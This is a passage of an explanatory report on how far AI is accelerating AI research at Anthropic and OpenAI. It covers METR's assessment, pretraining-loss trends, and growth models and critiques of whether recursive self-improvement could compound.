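| Anthropic: success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Task success |

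The 26% figure for work that Claude led comes from a post Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, and people supervised the work. The rise over six months is striking, but the figure measures who directed the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its projects to a model without finishing them any sooner.

Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) argues that the rise still implies that the average researcher's effective output more than doubled, provided the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Some of Kwa's colleagues at the evaluation group METR dispute this analysis.

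Eight times the code might yield only twice the research. Suppose, for illustration, that research output is proportional to cᵃ × h¹⁻ᵃ, where c is the amount of code, h is all other work and a is the weight of code. If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of 8ᵃ, which is 2 when a is one-third and about 1.5 when a is one-fifth.

Staff surveys give a larger number. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey, and found the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty judging how much AI speeds them up. Even accurate answers would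 only describe individuals. The company as a whole would speed up by less than four times if everyone wrote code four times as fast but then had to wait for the same computers.

OpenAI's figures on experiments are similarly hard to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as use of coding agents grew, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

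### Success on research tasks

Success rates come closer to showing what a model adds to the improver, because the tasks are pieces of AI research. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is a large gain in task performance, but it averages over very uneven skills. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run a trained model (inference). As agents take over the easy parts, the parts they fail at make up more of the remaining work and have more effect on how fast it gets done.

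Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. If they learn which tasks suit an agent, the success rate rises without any change in the model. If they assign harder tasks as models improve, the rate understates the progress. OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person, but this only partly controls for these effects.

Anthropic tests every new model by giving it the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

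In this test, two improvers start from the same code and face the same evaluator, as in a test of improver gain, and the later one does far better. A complete comparison would also give them equal budgets. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has. AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup came from a kernel that experts had already tuned, so it is a better guide to what remains in such code. The test also doesn't show how much earlier Claude models contributed to making Mythos Preview, since people with no help from AI could also have built a model that was better at speeding up code.

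### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff had access to the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

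The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only some of the uncertainty, since other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. From these results and evidence from inside the company, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This conclusion applies to well-specified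 tasks like those in benchmarks.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

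Small differences in the estimate matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting that threshold. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research, rather than more compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

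In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets its results as showing that Anthropic has passed a twofold speedup.

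### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the increase over the earlier rate of progress. If progress now runs at 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI's contribution would run at about 1.18 times the earlier rate. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times, AI accounts for only 0.32. AI's estimated contribution is therefore the product of two uncertain estimates, the size of the increase and AI's share of it.

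Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had the data to examine the most obvious alternative explanation, training compute, and that its staff are confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), also gives compute a smaller role than many outsiders had assumed. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research. Finding those algorithms takes many experiments, and each one needs chips.

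The timing is harder to reconcile with the 80%. The faster trend begins in October 2025, when agents were much weaker than a year later, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more at that stage. METR's judgment about AI's share applies to the present pace, but the measured slope covers the whole period, so part of the 1.9 comes from months when AI may have been a minor cause.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the other cause might be the introduction of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The index's slope had already roughly doubled once, in 2024, when OpenAI introduced these models. Nobody credited coding agents with that doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't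 change at the time but roughly doubled in late 2025, so Anthropic may have received the same benefit a year later.

This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's does. METR's staff had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not, but because of the redactions, no one else can judge whether that evidence rules the explanation out. Later data could help distinguish the two explanations, because a delayed benefit from reasoning training should raise the slope once, whereas help from AI should raise it further as the models improve.

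dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a one-time jump at the arrival of Mythos, a family of larger models than Anthropic's earlier ones. With that jump, a slope 1.63 times as steep after Mythos as before it fit the scores well. The trend still accelerates in this version, but part of the apparent speedup comes from a single increase in model size. The chart has too few models to tell, from the scores alone, whether the trend has a step and a gentler slope or a steeper slope with no step.

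### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

OpenAI has released data of another kind, which bear on a different stage of building a model. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text one token at a time. Its loss, or log-perplexity, on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, so the late arrival of reasoning training couldn't directly lower it.

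*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), examines the losses of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the models of 2026. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in about half a year as it did from 2022 to early 2026.

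Standard scaling laws predict that if compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the loss will fall by less each year. This is because the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a constant fraction each time compute grows by a constant factor. A faster fall therefore suggests better methods, a burst of extra compute, or both.

The sevenfold figure is high in large part because the earlier period was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from training after pretraining. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. Dividing the new rate by the rate during a long stall gives a large ratio, even if a company with well-functioning pretraining could have kept up the new rate all along.

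gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, develops this into an explanation that needs no contribution from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied ideas that its staff had accumulated in the meantime, and then scaled up quickly using compute that had become available. gw doesn't insist that this is true but considers it the null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that other theories have to beat. The timing supports it, since the faster fall starts at about the same date. It could also be only part of the story, because agents may have helped to fix the problems.

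The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's held-out sample is small and that the company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A new tokenizer changes what an average per token means. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend, but two capability indexes, one of them the Epoch index, do not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes a METR research note of December 5 on this gap. As a possible explanation, METR suggests that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. A model that predicts text better but gains less from long reasoning could then score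 no higher than the trend predicts. METR says that such notes get less review than its usual reports.

The evidence from the two companies doesn't show a single, shared acceleration. At Anthropic, progress on an index of finished models sped up by a factor that might be as low as slightly above one or as high as nearly three. At OpenAI, the loss of base models fell much faster, but the indexes stayed on trend. The faster fall in loss would still mean that the organization got better at improving its models if it came from better methods and not from a larger budget. The published curve shows only losses and dates, so it can't separate the contributions of agents, staff and chips or show whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration.

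### What people still supply

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) distinguishes the ability to carry out a post-training plan from the ability to rethink it, a difference that a single success rate can obscure. Post-training is the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent. Carrying out a plan includes preparing data, launching runs and repairing crashes, while rethinking it means recognizing that the plan itself is poor and replacing it.

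Most of the companies' strong results concern work of the first kind. The code-speed test and a project that Anthropic published in April 2026 both had a fixed goal and a fixed measure of success. In the April project, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's result alone and the result of training the strong model on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

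The agents proposed and ran every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond following instructions. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents didn't have to judge whether the score was a good guide to supervision in practice. People made that judgment about the evaluator in the self-improvement loop, as they do for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

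OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labor. When the company sorted its agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a minimal share. That measure may understate the agents' influence, since a decision takes fewer words than the code that implements it. OpenAI also tracked how often people intervened, which doesn't depend on the length of the output. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

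Anthropic has tried to test judgment directly. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had made a wrong choice. It showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

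In these moments, the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so it was easier to beat than usual. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of comparisons against poor choices and 20% against good ones, it would win half of all comparisons only if about two-thirds of the researchers' choices were poor. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because the models faced the same moments. It suggests that later models are somewhat better at recognizing when to change course, which is one part of rethinking a plan.

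People also check the results. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review took 10% of the total time before and stays as slow, even instant coding could make the process at most ten times as fast. The company has started to automate review too. Its automated reviewer checks every proposed change, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website before they reached users.

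## Whether the gains compound

Suppose an AI laboratory doubles the quality of its software every twelve months, then finds that its new agents design better agents than its old ones did, from the same start and on the same budget. This is an improver gain, but it may not compound. The laboratory might still need twelve months for each doubling because the remaining problems are harder. It might speed up once, to a doubling every six months, and stay there. The gains compound only if each doubling takes less time than the one before without extra staff or chips, for example ten months for the next doubling and eight for the one after that.

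People often confuse these claims, partly because they use one term for all of them. According to METR (2026), some writers call any feedback from a model's abilities to later models "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth that needs no people. Measurements can be just as ambiguous. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about 1.9 times as fast as before is consistent with either a one-time speedup or the start of compounding.

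### A model of research that feeds on itself

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new ideas, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let S be the level of the software, for example the amount of human-equivalent research it can do on a fixed set of chips. Its growth rate is

c · R^λ · S^(−β),

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding effort at any one time. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

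As long as people do the research, R grows only if someone hires more of them. If AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table shows how many months each successive doubling of S takes if the first takes 12.

| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
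| λ − β = 0.3 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| λ − β = −0.3 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

In the top row, each doubling takes 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, times as long as the last. An endless series of doublings would therefore take 1/(1 − 0.812) ≈ 5.3 times as long as the first doubling, or a little over five years. Physical limits would stop any real process before then, so the result means only that progress would become extremely fast until something the equation leaves out slowed it down.

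In the bottom row, λ is 1 and β is 1.3. Software at twice the level does research twice as fast, so it would easily win a swap test against its predecessor. It would also pass a test for recursive gain, because it would revise a given improver twice as fast. But the next doubling takes 2^1.3 ≈ 2.46 times as much research as the last one, so even at twice the speed it takes 1.23 times as long. Each generation could therefore be a better improver than the one before it while progress kept slowing down.

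A slowing process can also look explosive at first. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe a case in which AI takes over all the research and the first doubling of the software takes three days, but λ is only 0.9 times β. The software doubles about 30 times in the first year, which they equate to five years of progress at the pace of the time. The second year brings about a year and a half of progress at that same pace, and the third brings about one year.

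### Estimates of the returns to research

λ is greater than β whenever the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, so researchers try to estimate r from past progress. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | Measured gain from each update, number of tests |
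| Linear programming | 1.1 | Average progress, number of authors |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Average progress, number of authors |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Average progress, number of authors |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | Average progress, number of authors |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 28% progress a year, about 7% growth in programming jobs and degrees |

Eth and Davidson calculated the last figure, and the others are Epoch AI's. Epoch gives the chess estimate the most weight because Stockfish's developers measure how much each update strengthens the program and publish how many tests they run. The estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. In the next four fields, Epoch had only one average growth rate, and none of the estimates differs significantly from 1. For computer vision, the range is 0.8 to 2.4. Software seems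 to respond better to research than the US economy as a whole, where estimates of r are around 0.3.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is that r is between 1 and 4. They allow for up to a doubling of the measured values because scaffolds and other methods applied after training add to the gains, and up to another doubling because efficiency figures miss new abilities. Both allowances are judgments, and either could raise an estimate like the one for chess from below the threshold to above it.

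All of this describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's loop, in which people still do much of the work, could already sustain an acceleration. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

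- the return to research, which corresponds to r
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point
- the rise in the index from more efficient software.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate the index's response to software efficiency at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

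The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive by spring 2026. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. The staff probably overestimated their gains, which would make the loop weaker. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

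The conclusion also depends on the return to research. One estimate they cite has software efficiency growing tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return would be ln 10/ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. There are signs of this too, as OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

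### Whether computing power limits the loop

Epoch's version of the growth model assumes that thinking alone produces better software. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and an agent that thinks a thousand times faster still runs its experiments on chips of the same speed.

Suppose research effort is L^(1/3) × E^(2/3), where L is the work of researchers, human or artificial, and E is the compute for experiments. The exponents roughly match an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If E stays fixed while AI does the researchers' work, effort rises only as S^(1/3). Progress then accelerates only if r is above 3. Only two estimates in the table are above 3, those for satisfiability solvers and for algorithms in general, and neither measures progress in AI itself.

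Under that formula, adding researchers always helps. Another common one allows for the possibility that they run out of experiments to learn from:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. If ρ is −0.2 and both inputs start at 1, R starts at 1. As L grows without limit, its term vanishes and R approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* notes that under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. That speedup would be enormous but would happen only once.

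Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version, compute and researchers could readily replace each other. The other, based on experiments at the scale of frontier models, gave a conflicting result. Their later paper with Cunningham calls these findings inconclusive.

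Some historical evidence counts against a strongly negative ρ. The amount of compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and neither compute nor researchers have become a hard limit. But this evidence is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the best models, because those models have grown along with the supply of chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips. This works best if discoveries from small experiments carry over to large models. However, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many improvements therefore help mainly in large training runs. In the extreme case, better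 algorithms eventually stop helping unless the laboratory also gets more compute.

A laboratory with enough chips would still have to wait for training to finish. Forethought's essay on intelligence explosions calls the length of one cycle of improvement the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach a vertical asymptote unless this time shrinks toward zero. In the accelerating case above, the 21st doubling would take 1/64 as long as the first, or less than six days. If each training run took a month, the acceleration would have to end well before the 21st doubling unless each new model brought several doublings, though progress could still continue at a fast, steady rate.

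A company's computing power won't stay fixed in practice, since better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to a larger version of their model, where it can sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. They expect this loop to be slower. The company makes faster progress by using more inputs, so the gains aren't compounding in the strict sense.

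### The shape of published runs

Most self-improvement experiments are too short to show much about whether gains compound. SICA ran for 15 rounds and MetaSkill-Evolve for five or six. STOP's later changes tended to be smaller, and hyperagents leveled off within 200 rounds, at 0.640 with earlier experience and 0.610 without it. None of these experiments, nor those on the Darwin Gödel Machine or AIDE², showed gains per round that rose at a fixed cost.

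Benchmark scores can plateau even when improvement hasn't slowed. An agent that goes from 80% to 90% and then to 95% gains ten points and then five, but it halves its failures each time. Its average number of tasks per failure goes from 5 to 10 to 20, which is exponential growth. The same progress can look linear on one natural scale and exponential on another, a point made in Forethought's essay.

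The frozen base model is a better reason to expect these systems to level off. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in minutes, so its generation time is very short, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research. According to Forethought's essay, an agent with a frozen base model is therefore very unlikely to take off by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold. In the growth model, β would rise steeply as the agent used up the improvements its base model allowed.

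Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar verdict on the research as a whole in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, published in September and separate from Chen, Wang and Qu's survey with the same main title. They conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". There is thus evidence of improver gains but not of compounding, though few of the experiments included the swap tests needed to detect it.

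### Lambert's case for friction

Lambert doesn't expect gains to compound at the AI companies either. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that an intelligence explosion needs a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each step brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks models will become central to AI development and that 2026 will bring rapid progress. But he expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

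Two of his arguments correspond to the exponents in the growth model. He says putting more agents and compute on a problem leads to more repetition and waste, which means a low λ. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. That means a high β. Allen's evidence included the number of patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This peak suggests that ideas get harder to find, but it can't show whether β is greater than λ for AI, because inventors didn't become better at inventing with every patent.

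Lambert also argues that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in achieving it without damaging the model's other skills. His estimate comes from experience rather than measurement, but it's consistent with OpenAI's finding that its agents do well at monitoring training runs and badly at some kinds of coding.

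Cunningham and colleagues show how such narrowness could produce what they call a growth spurt. Suppose a model's training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that stage by 90% makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, and even making it free would only double the efficiency. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall. It would continue if AI also learned to improve the other stage, and they suggest that a narrow system might make this possible by discovering, for example, a method that lets models learn from far less data. Lambert's argument therefore depends on the hard parts of research staying hard for future models.

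### Naam's estimate of the loop's strength

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to stay extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive figures for AI's contribution translate into much smaller gains, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain their pace.

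Naam refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model for the strength of the loop. Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with the 0.56 implied by the survey of Anthropic's staff. With the paper's other values, a 16-point rise in the index would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. Naam's figure is therefore plausible if the staff greatly overestimated how much AI helps them. Better measurements of research productivity would help most to settle the question.

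Naam also argues that measured progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration. On the Epoch index, every doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points, so a straight line over time means the effective compute behind the models is growing exponentially. Compounding would make the line curve upward. A straight line is therefore some evidence against compounding, especially since companies were adding staff and chips at the same time, but it isn't evidence that progress is slow.

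The index may also be a poor guide to how useful models are in research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If later points are worth more to researchers than earlier ones, the loop could be getting stronger before the index's trend line starts to curve. Another measure, METR's time horizon, tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete. According to Forethought's essay, it could rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, even if the model still lacked other skills that people have.

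It would be better to plot any of these measures against total research effort than against calendar time, because compounding concerns how much progress the same inputs produce. Naam's calculation of the loop's strength avoids some of these problems. Rescaling the index would change both how much each point adds to research and how many points better software adds, and the two effects would cancel out.

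Naam published his essay in September 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate weakens his claim that there is no visible acceleration, but not his claim that the loop is too weak to sustain one. Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic. He thinks the argument rests on many assumptions and the answer may matter little in practice, because he expects AI to be far beyond human abilities by 2040 with or without an explosion.

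In the METR note from July, Cunningham and Whitfill discuss their own paper and list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or compute and skills that improve only in narrow areas. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.
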